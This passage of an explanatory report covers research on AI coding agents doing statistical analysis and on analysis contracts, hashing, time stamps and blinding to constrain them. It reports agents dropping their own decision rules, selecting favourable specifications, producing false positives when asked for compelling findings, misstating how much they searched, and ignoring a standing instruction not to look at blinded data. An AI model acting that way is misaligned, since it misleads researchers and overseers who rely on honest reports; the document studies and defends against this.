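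The auditor also did not consistently catch simple mistakes about the direction of an effect. In just under 1% of analyses, the agent got the direction wrong, for example by declaring the hypothesis supported when its estimate went against the prediction. The team therefore used a short program to compare the sign of each estimate with the prediction, since a deterministic check is better than the auditor for a question this simple.

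### Verdicts that change when estimates do not

The largest change in conclusions appears in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, in which another team led by Alizadeh asked agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The team ran two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each per prompt. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, an analysis script, a table of estimates and a conclusion. One prompt was neutral, and another, the confirmatory prompt, told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis.

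Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and 18 of 20 with the confirmatory prompt. Its estimates changed much less. The average share that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. A comparison of the estimates alone would have suggested that the prompt had almost no effect.

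The researchers explain the change by what they call rule avoidance. A decision rule states in advance which results will count as support, for example at least four of six coefficients negative with p below 0.05. Claude Code wrote such a rule in 11 of its 20 neutral plans and in only 8 of its 20 confirmatory plans. But the paper's own counts suggest that missing rules explain only a small part of the change:

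| Claude Code's plan | Neutral prompt: runs finding support | Confirmatory prompt: runs finding support |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a decision rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| Contained no decision rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |
| All runs | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The figures are ranges because the paper gives "at least 10" for the runs without a rule. If the runs with and without rules had each kept their neutral rate of support, three extra plans without a rule would have raised total support from two to about three. Instead, support became nearly universal in both groups.

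A better explanation is that Claude Code stopped applying the rules it had written. Conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from ten to two. In three confirmatory runs, the agent loosened its criterion. In one, it adopted a new counting rule after seeing that 16 of 18 effects pointed the right way, and in another it relied on a result with p = 0.10. A decision rule is therefore useful only if someone checks that the conclusion follows from it.

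Codex hardly changed its verdicts, reporting support for the hypothesis in three neutral runs and five confirmatory ones. None of its neutral plans had a section stating a decision rule, so it had little to abandon. But it used either/or criteria in five confirmatory runs, compared with one neutral run. These criteria count the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures of immigration gives a significant negative coefficient, which gives it two chances to succeed. The share of Codex's estimates that were significantly positive, and so contradicted the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% in the neutral runs to 5.0% in the confirmatory ones. The paper interprets this as a sign that the prompt did not steer Codex's choices, but steering would also produce fewer contrary results. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain the fall too.

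The agents also ran more specifications than they had planned. Claude Code planned about 20 per run and executed about 53. Many of the extra ones were probably harmless, since its duplicate models were mostly repeated robustness checks on one preferred specification, and the table of estimates was available for anyone to check. But a large surplus gives the agent more results to choose from when it writes the conclusion. The choice of specifications explained only about 1% of the variance among the estimates within a Claude Code run but 60% of the variation in its verdicts. For Codex, the figures were 22% and 26%.

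Human researchers can also draw conclusions that don't match their estimates. In a 2022 study led by Nate Breznau, 73 teams tested the same immigration hypothesis, and the share of a team's results that supported it explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. The teams were not told to find support for the hypothesis, so the study doesn't show whether people would have changed their verdicts as readily as Claude Code did.

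In SocSci-Repro-Bench, where agents rerun existing code, Alizadeh and colleagues tested confirmatory wording by asking agents for the results closest to the original paper's. Claude Code's accuracy rose by less than one percentage point and Codex's by 12. These gains are weak evidence that the wording is harmless, because the correct answer in these tasks is normally the published one. An agent that leaned towards the published result would score better whether or not its analysis had improved.

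### Does a stated belief matter?

Studies of human analysts give conflicting evidence on whether prior beliefs affect results. In both the soccer study and Breznau's immigration study, researchers' prior beliefs had no strong association with their results. But George Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed the immigration study and found that beliefs did matter. Among 42 teams with a stated position, those that favoured immigration tended to report that it raises support for welfare, and those that opposed it tended to report that it lowers it. The two groups' estimates differed by 0.028 on average, which means that for each percentage point added to the immigrant share of the population, their estimates of the change in welfare support were 2.8 percentage points apart.

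Researchers can assign beliefs to agents, whereas human analysts who oppose immigration may also differ from other analysts in training or discipline. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* used a third prompt stating that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and favoured tougher immigration laws. The average standardized estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The number of runs that found support for the hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, increases that could be due to chance. Bertran and colleagues also found a small difference between their Negative and Positive personas.

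Miao and colleagues found a much stronger effect. One of their four questions was the same immigration question, and the others concerned coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each with a short paragraph stating a belief based on a real position in the literature. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and never asked for a particular result. They ran each persona 20 times using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 160 runs.

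The procedure required ten rounds of analysis. In each round, the agent fitted ten specifications, recorded its reasons and saw the results before planning the next round. It then chose one of the 100 specifications to report as its final result. On the immigration question, the gap between the two personas' final estimates was 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams. Opposing personas also diverged on the other three questions.

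According to the records, agents with opposing personas got nearly identical results in the first round. Their average results then moved further apart over successive rounds, and the final choice of what to report widened the gap again. In one pair, both agents found essentially the same small negative association between immigration and support for welfare in a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent took this as consistent evidence for its view. The pro-immigration agent noted that differences between countries might explain the association and added controls for them. Either response would be reasonable from a human analyst, but each agent became critical only when the result went against its assigned belief.

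The agents' choice of measure followed the same pattern. Specifications that used the existing stock of immigrants mostly gave negative effects, while those that used the flow of new arrivals tended to give positive ones. The odds that the pro-immigration persona used flows were 2.2 times those of the anti-immigration persona. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes, the personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008 that cannot reflect a real relationship.

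The gap in statistical significance was far larger between the opposing agents than between the human teams. The agents' z statistics, which measure how many standard errors an estimate is from zero, differed by 5.7 on average, compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

The length of the search is the most likely reason that belief affected the results here but hardly affected those of Bertran's or Alizadeh's agents, since the personas agreed at the start and diverged only as they saw more results. The measurements also differed. Miao and colleagues compared two opposite beliefs and looked at the single result each agent chose, whereas Alizadeh's team compared one belief with none and averaged all the estimates in a run. The model may also matter, although Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Codex and GPT-5.4. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) reports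 that the newest models appear to resist this kind of persona. None of these experiments varied only the length of the search, so the explanation remains a guess. In any case, leaving one's beliefs out of the request is a sensible precaution that takes no extra work.

### Why the finished report gives little away

Miao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 review all 160 final analyses for errors serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. It passed 137 (86%), with no significant difference between opposing personas. Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training examined 40 of the analyses, three reviewers to each, without knowing that an agent had written them. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78%). The reviewers did not agree closely (0.30 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so "no major error" is a looser standard than it sounds.

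These reviewers saw a structured summary with about as much detail as a published paper. Bertran and colleagues' auditor read full transcripts and rejected more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs. The two experiments gave their agents different instructions, so their results aren't strictly comparable. But a transcript includes evidence of the other 99 specifications, which a summary of just one leaves out.

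A reviewer can't tell from one good analysis how many others the agent could have reported, so Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that an acceptable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme. It is similar to a p-value, except that the analysis varies instead of the data. To estimate it, they ran agents with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and neutral personas, logged over 6,000 specifications and kept the 4,392 that passed review. They then doubled the share of these that were at least as extreme as the reported result in the same direction, as in a two-sided test. The whole set cost about $100.

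If the human teams' reports had been typical draws from this collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant reports. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Some of the excess could instead come from methods that the agents seldom tried, since only about 80% of the human specifications used methods that also appeared in the agents' collection. Gunsilius and colleagues also object that the m-value depends on which personas the collection includes, and Miao and colleagues acknowledge this. Adding a more extreme anti-immigration persona would make extreme negative results look more ordinary, even if the data and the reported analysis stayed the same.

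### Asking for a compelling finding

A user can also bias an analysis without favoring a particular conclusion. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a result with p at or below 0.05 in 54% to 98% of runs. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1 Sol.

When there are no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive among k independent tests at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95ᵏ. An analyst would therefore reach the 54% rate by reporting the best of about 15 such tests, and the 88% rate by reporting the best of about 41. The agents' specifications overlap, so these are not counts of the tests they ran. The request encourages false positives because it asks for the most striking of many possible results, and in data with no effects that result is false.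 The agents could have answered that they had found nothing compelling, but often they did not.

Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had considered. Gunsilius and colleagues show that this doesn't restore the error rate, because the agent had already used the data to decide which analyses to consider. Their method uses the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of the first attempt.

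1. The agent completes its analysis and reports a p-value, p.
2. The researcher draws many smaller samples from the data and runs the agent's code on each. Some samples give a p-value at or below the original, and so look at least as favourable. The rest look less favourable.
3. Fresh copies of the agent get the original request, each with one of these samples. The researcher records how often they choose the same analysis on the favourable samples (a₁) and on the others (a₀).
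4. The corrected p-value is

p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

The correction uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of data this favourable given that the agent chose this analysis. Without conditioning on the agent's choice, that probability is p. Suppose that p = 0.03 and that the agent picks this analysis in 80% of samples this favourable but only 40% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.024 / (0.024 + 0.388), or about 0.058, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. If the agent picks the analysis equally often in both cases, the p-value stays at 0.03.

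The ratio of the corrected to the original p-value, about 1.9 in this example, measures how strongly the agent's choice depends on the results. Gunsilius and colleagues found a ratio of nearly 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol when they asked for the most statistically compelling result in data from a well-known study of the minimum wage. Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same specification. On the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it did not search for a result is therefore poor evidence that it didn't.

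In simulations, the correction reduced the false-positive rate to near 5%. It needs many extra runs and works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often, which is unlikely after a request such as "find me something interesting". It also requires that the user wrote the request without looking at the data. A user who reads the first result and then rewords the request makes a selection that the replays cannot reproduce.

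### How much of the analysis the request should fix

Fixing only the estimand doesn't prevent steering, because the agent can still choose the specification. Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand in every condition, and agents with confirmation-seeking personas still found far more support for the hypothesis. When Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment with the estimand fixed in advance, similar gaps appeared between the opposing personas.

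A more detailed request leaves agents fewer choices to make. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the soccer study and let them deviate where they thought it justified. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original estimate, and the choices left open by the documentation did not change the conclusion. Memory may have helped, since the models are most likely to remember the published findings for the soccer dataset. Gunsilius and colleagues agree that specifying the whole analysis in the request would remove this source of selection, but note that it would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. That flexibility matters a good deal in exploratory work and much less in a confirmatory test.

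## Writing an analysis plan that a program can check

An analysis contract is a pre-registered plan written as structured fields that a program can compare with what an agent ran. The idea predates AI agents. *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigor by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine-Readable* proposed writing a hypothesis test precisely enough for a computer to evaluate whether the data support the prediction. This precision matters more with agents, which can make dozens of analytic choices in a few minutes. Those choices are hard to check against a plan in ordinary prose, which usually leaves out some that change the results.

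### What prose leaves out

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, as part of the same project as the immigration experiment described above. The same two agents, Claude Code and Codex, had to reproduce 72 coefficients from a 2014 article by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan on the same question. The agents always had the data, but the team varied what else they received across five conditions: the research question alone; the methods text; the methods text and published results; the methods text, published results and original code; and the complete replication package with web access.

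A coefficient counted as an exact match if it had the same significance stars and its odds ratio and z-score were correct to three decimal places. Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients on average. Codex matched 1.1% with the methods text and 39.4% when it also had the published results. With the code, both agents reproduced essentially everything, apart from one mismatch caused by a misprinted star in the article.

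The agents did much better on the broad findings. With the least information, Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% of coefficients and Codex for 78%, and both exceeded 91% once they had a description of the model. That may be enough for a reader who only wants to know the direction of an effect, but an auditor could not tell whether an agent had deviated from the plan or read the same sentence differently.

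Alizadeh and colleagues traced most of the persistent errors to four choices that neither the article nor its supplement mentions:

- how to treat the code 999,996, which meant "no answer" in the 1996 income variable;
- whether to count people outside the labour force as not self-employed or as missing;
- how to fit each survey's education codes into three categories;
- which country to use as the baseline in the regression.

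The agents made defensible choices that differed from run to run, and the sample size varied by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. The original code specified all four choices. The experiment probably understates the problem, because the team had already given the agents other details missing from the article, such as how to match the country codes in two survey waves.

A methods section may not help an agent much in reproducing an analysis. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data and a central claim from each of 180 published studies. Its estimate came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in 24% of studies when it had the full paper, 24% when the methods section was removed, and 22% when it had only the abstract. For some studies the team had only data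 from a later replication, which lowers the match rate in all three conditions, and the model may have remembered some of the papers. Even so, an agent that has read a prose description of an analysis will not necessarily run that analysis.

Clinical trial protocols, which investigators write specifically to set the analysis in advance, have similar gaps. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (Kahan, Forbes and Cro, 2020) summarizes two reviews of protocols. Between 11% and 20% of the protocols named no statistical model for the main outcome, 42% named one but omitted essential detail, and 66% to 77% did not mention missing data.

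Plans written on a form with set fields leave fewer analysis choices open. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* compared 53 plans written on a structured form with 53 written on a mostly free-form one. When one plan of each kind was picked at random, the structured plan was more restrictive 49 percentage points more often than the free-form plan was. Reviewers had also checked the structured plans for completeness, so the form may not explain the whole difference. Neither format removed every open choice.

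### The fields of a contract

Suppose that an invented trial tests a treatment on 2,000 participants, 1,000 in each arm, and measures their symptoms after 12 weeks with a score whose standard deviation is 10. The investigators plan a two-sided Welch t-test of this one outcome at α = 0.05. The standard error of the difference between the arms is

√(10²/1,000 + 10²/1,000) ≈ 0.447 points,

so the test rejects the null hypothesis if the means differ by more than about 0.88 points. Many articles describe their plans in no more detail than this, but it still leaves an agent a good deal of freedom.

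The contract first needs to establish *data identity* with a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. A file name is not enough, because an agent that fails to load a file can generate stand-in data and save it under the same name. A count of *expected rows* lets a program catch a partial load or a duplicated record before any test runs. It would have exposed the runs in the eye-disease study that analysed the wrong number of eyes.

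*Exclusions* need a rule that determines exactly who is excluded. "Remove outliers" is too vague because the agent must still choose a cutoff and decide whether to apply it within each arm or to the whole sample. If nobody is to be excluded, the entry should be "none", because a blank field could also mean that the planner forgot to fill it in.

The *outcome* field names the column, the time point, the unit and whether a high score is good or bad. Trial files often hold the same score from several visits, and an agent can choose among them if the plan doesn't specify one. The unit can also change the result. Gao and Xiao's agents found that trading volume rose in dollars and fell in shares. The *estimand* field defines what the analysis compares, here the mean in the treatment arm minus the mean in the control arm, with all participants counted in the arm to which the trial assigned them.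 If the plan leaves the estimand unspecified, the agent can also analyse only the people who completed their treatment, and report whichever result looks better.

The name of a *test* can be ambiguous too. R's standard t-test command runs Welch's version, but the one in SciPy, a common Python library, runs Student's version, which assumes equal variances. *Sidedness* matters more in this trial. If the arms differ by 0.80 points, the two-sided p-value is 0.074 and the one-sided p-value is 0.037. An agent that chooses the direction of a one-sided test after seeing the difference has a false-positive rate of 10% instead of 5%.

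An agent can also reach significance through its choice of *covariates*. If the score at the start of the trial has a correlation of 0.6 with the final score, adjusting for it reduces the standard error by a fifth, to about 0.36. A difference of 0.80 points would then be significant, with p = 0.025. Adjusting would be a good plan, but an agent that runs the analysis with and without the adjustment and reports only one version is searching for a significant result. The invented trial uses no covariates, which makes the run easier to check but loses some precision.

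Protocols omit the *missing data* field more often than any other. *Evidence of unexplained discrepancies between planned and conducted statistical analyses* points out that changing how missing values are handled can alter both the estimated effect and its standard error. Naming a method may not be enough. Multiple imputation, for example, fills each gap several times with plausible values, and the analyst still has to choose the variables and model that generate those values, the number of filled-in datasets and how to combine them.

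The *number of tests* and *alpha* together set the error rate. With five independent outcomes, an alpha of 0.05 and no correction, the chance of at least one false positive is 23%. An agent with no stated alpha may apply a much looser standard, as Liu's forecasting agents did. The *decision rule* must give a verdict for every possible result, including a significant effect in the wrong direction. Agents can omit this rule even from elaborate plans, as Codex did in the immigration experiment.

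Listing the *required outputs* in the plan makes omissions detectable. In *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, Waks and Glocker (2026) imagine a set of results that lacks a file. The results are deficient if the contract requires that file but acceptable if the contract makes it optional. A reviewer who sees only the results can't tell which contract applies, however capable the reviewer is.

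The last field, *permitted adaptations*, lists what the agent may change without asking. If it is empty, the agent might treat a crash as permission to simplify the model, or a strict checker might flag a harmless rerun.

### A complete contract

The table shows a contract for the invented trial. A data manager who took no part in the analysis has confirmed that the final file has no missing scores, so a missing value during the run would indicate a loading error.

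| Field | Entry | What a program compares |
|---|---|---|
| Data identity | `trial_final.csv` and its hash | Hash of the file that the run opened |
| Expected rows | 2,000, one per participant; 1,000 per arm | Row counts after loading and in the test |
| Exclusions | None | Rows loaded and rows tested |
| Outcome | `score_w12`: symptom score at week 12, 0 to 100, higher is worse; standard deviation about 10 | Column used, its range and its spread |
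| Estimand | Mean in treatment arm minus mean in control arm, by assigned arm | Groups and order of subtraction |
| Test | Welch's t-test, two-sided | Function and options in the code |
| Covariates | None | Variables passed to the test |
| Missing data | None expected; stop if any appear | Count of missing scores |
| Number of tests | 1 | Tests run, including abandoned ones |
| Alpha | 0.05 | Threshold used for the verdict |
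| Decision rule | p ≤ 0.05 and difference below 0: "lowers symptoms". p ≤ 0.05 and difference above 0: "raises symptoms". Otherwise: "no difference shown" | Verdict recomputed from the results |
| Required outputs | Script, log, and a results file with the size, mean and standard deviation of each arm, the difference, standard error, 95% interval, t, degrees of freedom and p | Presence and content of each file |
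| Permitted adaptations | Rerun after a crash with every field unchanged, and log it; otherwise stop and ask | Differences between attempts |

With these numbers, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.25 points. "No difference shown" is therefore a fair summary of a non-significant result, but "no effect" would be too strong.

A planner can test a contract before freezing it. Kahan and colleagues recommend writing the analysis code and trying it on simulated data, because a planner who can't write the code has probably left something undecided. The reproduction experiment is a good reason to attach that code to the contract. The agent then only has to run the script and write the report, which is acceptable in a confirmatory test. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists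 34 choices that researchers can exploit, and a planner can check whether the contract's fields settle each one.

An agent can also draft the contract. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that converts a free-text protocol into a structured specification, which every later agent must treat as authoritative. One of these agents writes the analysis script, and the system runs it on synthetic data whose true answer is hidden from that agent. A mistake in the conversion would affect every later step, so a person should compare the specification's fields with the protocol before the later agents use them.

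### Two published formats

In *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a question about brain scans into a plan with six parts, C = (θ, D_disc, D_rep, Z, M₀, G). Waks and Glocker propose a "study contract" with eight parts, C_v = (Q, D, A, M, R, O, H, Π), where v is the version a person approved. They designed it for computational research, such as experiments that train the same model many times with different random seeds.

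| Purpose | CONFIRM plan | Study contract |
|---|---|---|
| Question | θ: estimand, including outcome and expected direction | Q: question and how broad a claim it may support |
| Data | D_disc and D_rep: datasets for discovery and replication | D: data identity |
| Comparison | Groups (part of θ); Z: covariates | A: arms |
| Amount of work | M₀: declared number of tests | R: list of expected runs |
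| Standard for a claim | G: pass thresholds | M: metrics and decision rules; O: evidence duties |
| Approval | No field | H: approvals and who holds authority |
| Changes | No field; the system has fixed rules for follow-up plans | Π: adaptation policy |

One CONFIRM plan tests whether the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, is smaller in people with dementia than in healthy people. It adjusts for age, sex, head size, site and scanner, and declares one comparison. To pass, the result must be significant at the 0.05 level and replicate in a second dataset. The design must also have 80% power, and at least 60% of a fixed set of alternative analyses must agree. The default set has 24 analyses, which independently include or omit head size and site, apply one of three outlier rules, and use ordinary or robust regression.

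CONFIRM does not rely on the declared number of tests. It corrects for

M_eff = max(M₀, M_history, M_observed),

the largest of the declared number, the number in the agent's history and the number of outcomes or brain regions actually fitted. An agent that declares one test but runs 20 must reach p ≤ 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Understating the number therefore gains it nothing, provided the history is complete.

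The study contract's list of runs guards against reporting only the successful ones. If the plan has 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for all 24, and retries do not add to the total. A reader who saw only the 20 successes might find nothing wrong with them. Each evidence duty also specifies whether a program or a person must check it, and whether anyone may waive it. A missing test at an outside site could block a claim about many sites but still allow a narrower claim about the benchmark.

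The formats differ mainly because of who writes the analysis code. In CONFIRM, fixed scripts fit every model, and the language model only drafts plans and summaries. The scripts settle the details that a six-part plan omits, but someone has to write scripts for each type of analysis. A study contract suits agents that write their own code, but it has no separate fields for covariates, missing data or alpha, so a planner would have to put these under metrics and decision rules. The study contract is also less finished, because Waks and Glocker have implemented its rules for admitting and retrying runs but have only specified the enforcement of more general adaptations. The contract for the invented trial combines CONFIRM's statistical detail with the study contract's required evidence and adaptation policy.

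### Strict and conditional plans

A strict plan allows one analysis, while a conditional plan has branches of the form "if X, use test Y". *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* argues that a strict plan can lock researchers into a faulty analysis, and that steps that depend on the data invalidate the inference unless the analysis accounts for them. The tumour example involved both dangers. The better choice depends on how likely the planned test is to fail and whether the planner can foresee how it would fail.

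Kahan and colleagues allow a plan to branch only if the rule for choosing a branch is deterministic, meaning that any two people who follow it will get the same result. For example, a plan could use multiple imputation if more than 5% of outcomes are missing, and analyse only complete cases otherwise. As a bad example, they quote a protocol that would keep certain variables if they were "significant or quasi-significant" and might transform the outcome to deal with outliers. Their rewritten version has no branches. It keeps every variable, leaves the outcome untransformed and includes the code.

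A deterministic rule can still be invalid. "Use a one-sided test in whichever direction the difference points" gives everyone the same answer but doubles the false-positive rate. Kahan and colleagues warn that more widely accepted rules, such as stepwise selection of covariates, can also bias estimates or standard errors. Rules that depend on facts unrelated to the difference between the arms, such as the total number of missing scores, are usually safer. For other rules, the planner should simulate the whole procedure, including every branch, before the data arrive.

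For the invented trial, a strict plan is better than one with a branch that switches from Welch's test to the Mann–Whitney test if the scores fail a normality check. With 2,000 scores, a normality check can flag departures too small to matter, and Welch's test works well for comparing means in samples this large. The switch would also change the estimand, as in the example of the two server pools. A branch makes more sense when a planned method depends on an assumption that often fails, as the Cox model's did in the eye-disease data. A plan for that study could have required the diagnostic check and named the model to use if the assumption failed.

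Long projects need more flexibility, so Waks and Glocker suggest freezing the policy for making changes and letting the path of the research vary. The policy sets which decisions may depend on earlier results, how far any search may go and when it must stop. Anything outside those limits needs new approval or becomes exploratory. The pre-registration template that Vaccaro proposes for experiments on AI agents takes a similar approach to pilot studies. For instance, researchers might plan to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in the pilot is below 20%.

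Every branch in an analysis plan adds something to check, and the plan needs to define the condition that triggers the branch as exactly as it defines the test. For example, if the choice of analysis depends on the share of missing outcomes, an agent that can decide what counts as missing can also decide which analysis to run.

### Contracts for exploratory work

Fixing one test and one decision rule would defeat the purpose of exploratory work. But *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that researchers can still pre-register the data preparation and analysis steps when they plan no confirmatory tests. An exploratory contract for an agent could keep the data fields and required outputs, leave the test open, limit the number of specifications and require a log of them all. Instead of a decision rule, it could require the report to label every finding as exploratory. If the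 aim is to see how far a result depends on the specification, Vaccaro recommends listing all the variants in advance and reporting every one.

CONFIRM has a looser standard for such work, called Screen, which users must choose before they see results. Under Screen, a claim has to survive correction for the number of tests, and the analysis has to adjust for any measured site, scanner or software difference associated with the predictor, but the claim doesn't have to replicate.

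Wei and colleagues also allow limited exploration after a plan fails. The language model may propose a new outcome of the same type, a subgroup or an extra covariate. It may not remove a covariate or change the main question, predictor, expected direction, datasets or thresholds. Each new hypothesis adds to the number of tests. One plan tested whether older people have larger ventricles (the fluid-filled spaces in the brain) but did not adjust for the version of the software that processed the scans. The system withheld the claim because the software version was associated with age. The model proposed three revisions, and a validator rejected one because it restricted the sample to a subgroup that was not permitted. The other two passed, but passing on data already searched counts only as exploratory support, so the system tested them again on data it had held back.

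Holding back data for a confirmatory test reduces the test's power. If the investigators in the invented trial let an agent explore the data from half of the participants and kept the other 1,000 for one confirmatory test, the smallest true difference they could detect with 80% power would rise from 1.25 to about 1.8 points. If they already have a hypothesis they care about, they would do better to test it on all 2,000 participants first and let the agent explore afterwards.

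## Freezing the plan and recording the run

An analysis contract only constrains an agent if nobody can quietly change it once results exist. A careful run therefore has five steps:

1. Compute a hash of the plan, the data and the analysis code.
2. Time-stamp the hashes somewhere the agent cannot write.
3. Keep the outcomes away from the agent until the plan is locked.
4. Run the locked analysis.
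5. Record every attempt in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but no edits.

### What a hash proves

A contract identifies its data by a cryptographic hash, a code that a fixed formula computes from the file. The widely used SHA-256 formula turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. The same contents always give the same code, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code, so if an auditor recomputes a plan's hash and it matches the recorded one, the plan has not changed.

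A matching hash doesn't show when someone wrote the plan, whether the plan is good or whether the agent followed it. Two hashes can also differ for trivial reasons. Some version-control software converts the invisible characters that end each line of a text file, which changes the hash but not the words. *prereg*, a free tool for freezing plans, turns this conversion off for the files it locks.

The lock should cover everything that could change the result, including the agent's prompt and exact model version. *SlowLab* (2026), which tested AI agents on a year of experiments that they could not undo, used software that would not start unless 167 files matched their recorded hashes and the prompts, model identities and computing environment were also unchanged. The lock omitted the pre-registration documents themselves. The team had published them before the run and recorded their hashes afterwards,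 so the omission probably did little harm, but it shows that the plan itself is easy to leave out.

### What a time stamp proves

The date on a file is weak evidence because whoever controls the computer can set its clock, so a useful time stamp comes from a third party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes several, including trusted time-stamping services, public append-only logs and OpenTimestamps, which links a hash to the Bitcoin blockchain. Only the hash leaves the computer, so the plan can stay confidential.

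An outside time stamp proves that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that it was written before anyone ran the analysis. An analyst could try fifty specifications on Monday, write a plan around the best one and get a genuine time stamp on Tuesday.

An OpenTimestamps proof usually takes a few hours to reach a Bitcoin block, and the date of that block is the latest date on which the plan could have been written. An agent that gets the data immediately may finish before then, in which case the proof will be dated later than the results and won't show that the plan came first. Whoever controls the data should therefore hold them back until the time stamp is complete. *Plan Pointers and Record-Directive Form in Budgeted Verification of Inherited Agent Memory* (2026) describes a study in which the team made the OpenTimestamps proofs only after the run had started. The team could still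 show that the plan came first because it had also deposited the plan with the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry that records its own times.

### Public registry or private repository

Many teams keep their frozen plans in a repository, a folder whose software stores every saved version (called a commit). *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) uses a repository and acknowledges that the order of events is "documented by our own records rather than externally attested". *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) calls its plan "pre-specified rather than pre-registered" because the team never filed it with a public registry. Other researchers would do well to make the same distinction.

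| Location of the plan | What an outsider can check | What the team could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | Only the history that the team chooses to share | Rewrite the history before sharing it |
| Private repository with an outside time stamp | That this plan existed by a certain date | Time-stamp many plans and show one |
| Public repository | The plan, and roughly when it became public | Rewrite the history, though other people may have copies |
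| Public registry | The plan and its date, both held by a third party | Run the analysis before registering |

A public registry also makes it harder to register many plans and report only the one that worked. OSF makes every registration public within four years, and AsPredicted, another registry, flags and blocks near-duplicates. The main drawback is that an OSF registration takes 48 hours to come into force unless every administrator of the project approves it sooner, but that is a short wait for a confirmatory test. A company that can't publish its plans can use a private repository with an outside time stamp, but its readers have to trust that there were no other plans.

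The agent should not hold the registry's access token. Before *prereg* registers a plan, it normally prompts a person to type a phrase that names the draft. Its documentation describes this prompt as a guard against accidents rather than a security boundary, because an agent that can read the OSF access token can contact OSF directly. The documentation recommends storing the token where each use requires a person's approval.

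### Keeping the outcomes out of reach

If the data do not exist yet, a time stamp is enough to show that the plan came first. But agents mostly analyse existing datasets, and an agent can open a file and compare the outcomes in seconds. The plan should at least record what people and agents had already seen. *prereg* has four levels for this, from "nothing run" to "results seen". If the project keeps a record of its runs, the tool rejects a claim to have seen less than that record shows. Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried before registering. An honest report helps the reader, but it doesn't correct for the effect of trying many options on the results.

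Giving the agent a file without the real outcomes is safer. In the invented trial from the previous section, the data manager could shuffle the 2,000 symptom scores among the participants. The agent could then write and debug the whole script on a file with the right columns, spread and missing-value codes, while learning almost nothing about the treatment. Replacing the arm names with A and B would be a weaker safeguard, because the agent could still see the difference between the arms and choose a test that made it significant. If the plan includes covariates, the data manager can shuffle the arm labels instead, to preserve the relationship between covariates and scores.

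Shuffling also tests the script. If the data manager shuffles the scores 1,000 times and runs the script on each copy, about 50 copies should give p ≤ 0.05. Many more than 50 would mean that the script produces too many false positives. But the shuffle has to preserve the structure of the data. In a trial that assigned patients to arms and measured both eyes, shuffling each eye's score separately would remove the correlation between a patient's eyes, so the test would miss the error of treating them as independent.

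Particle physicists have long used blinding, which means hiding the critical part of their data until they have settled the method. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, built blinding into a system of agents that analyses old collider data. The agents work first with simulated data and then with a random 10% of the critical data, and the system stops until a person approves the full analysis. Using the 10% weakens the blinding slightly, because the person can ask for changes after seeing the results from it, and the final analysis includes the same data.

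The larger weakness is that the blinding relies on a standing instruction to the agents not to look, which they can ignore, as they did with the injection count in the eye-disease study. Blocking their access to the file is better protection.

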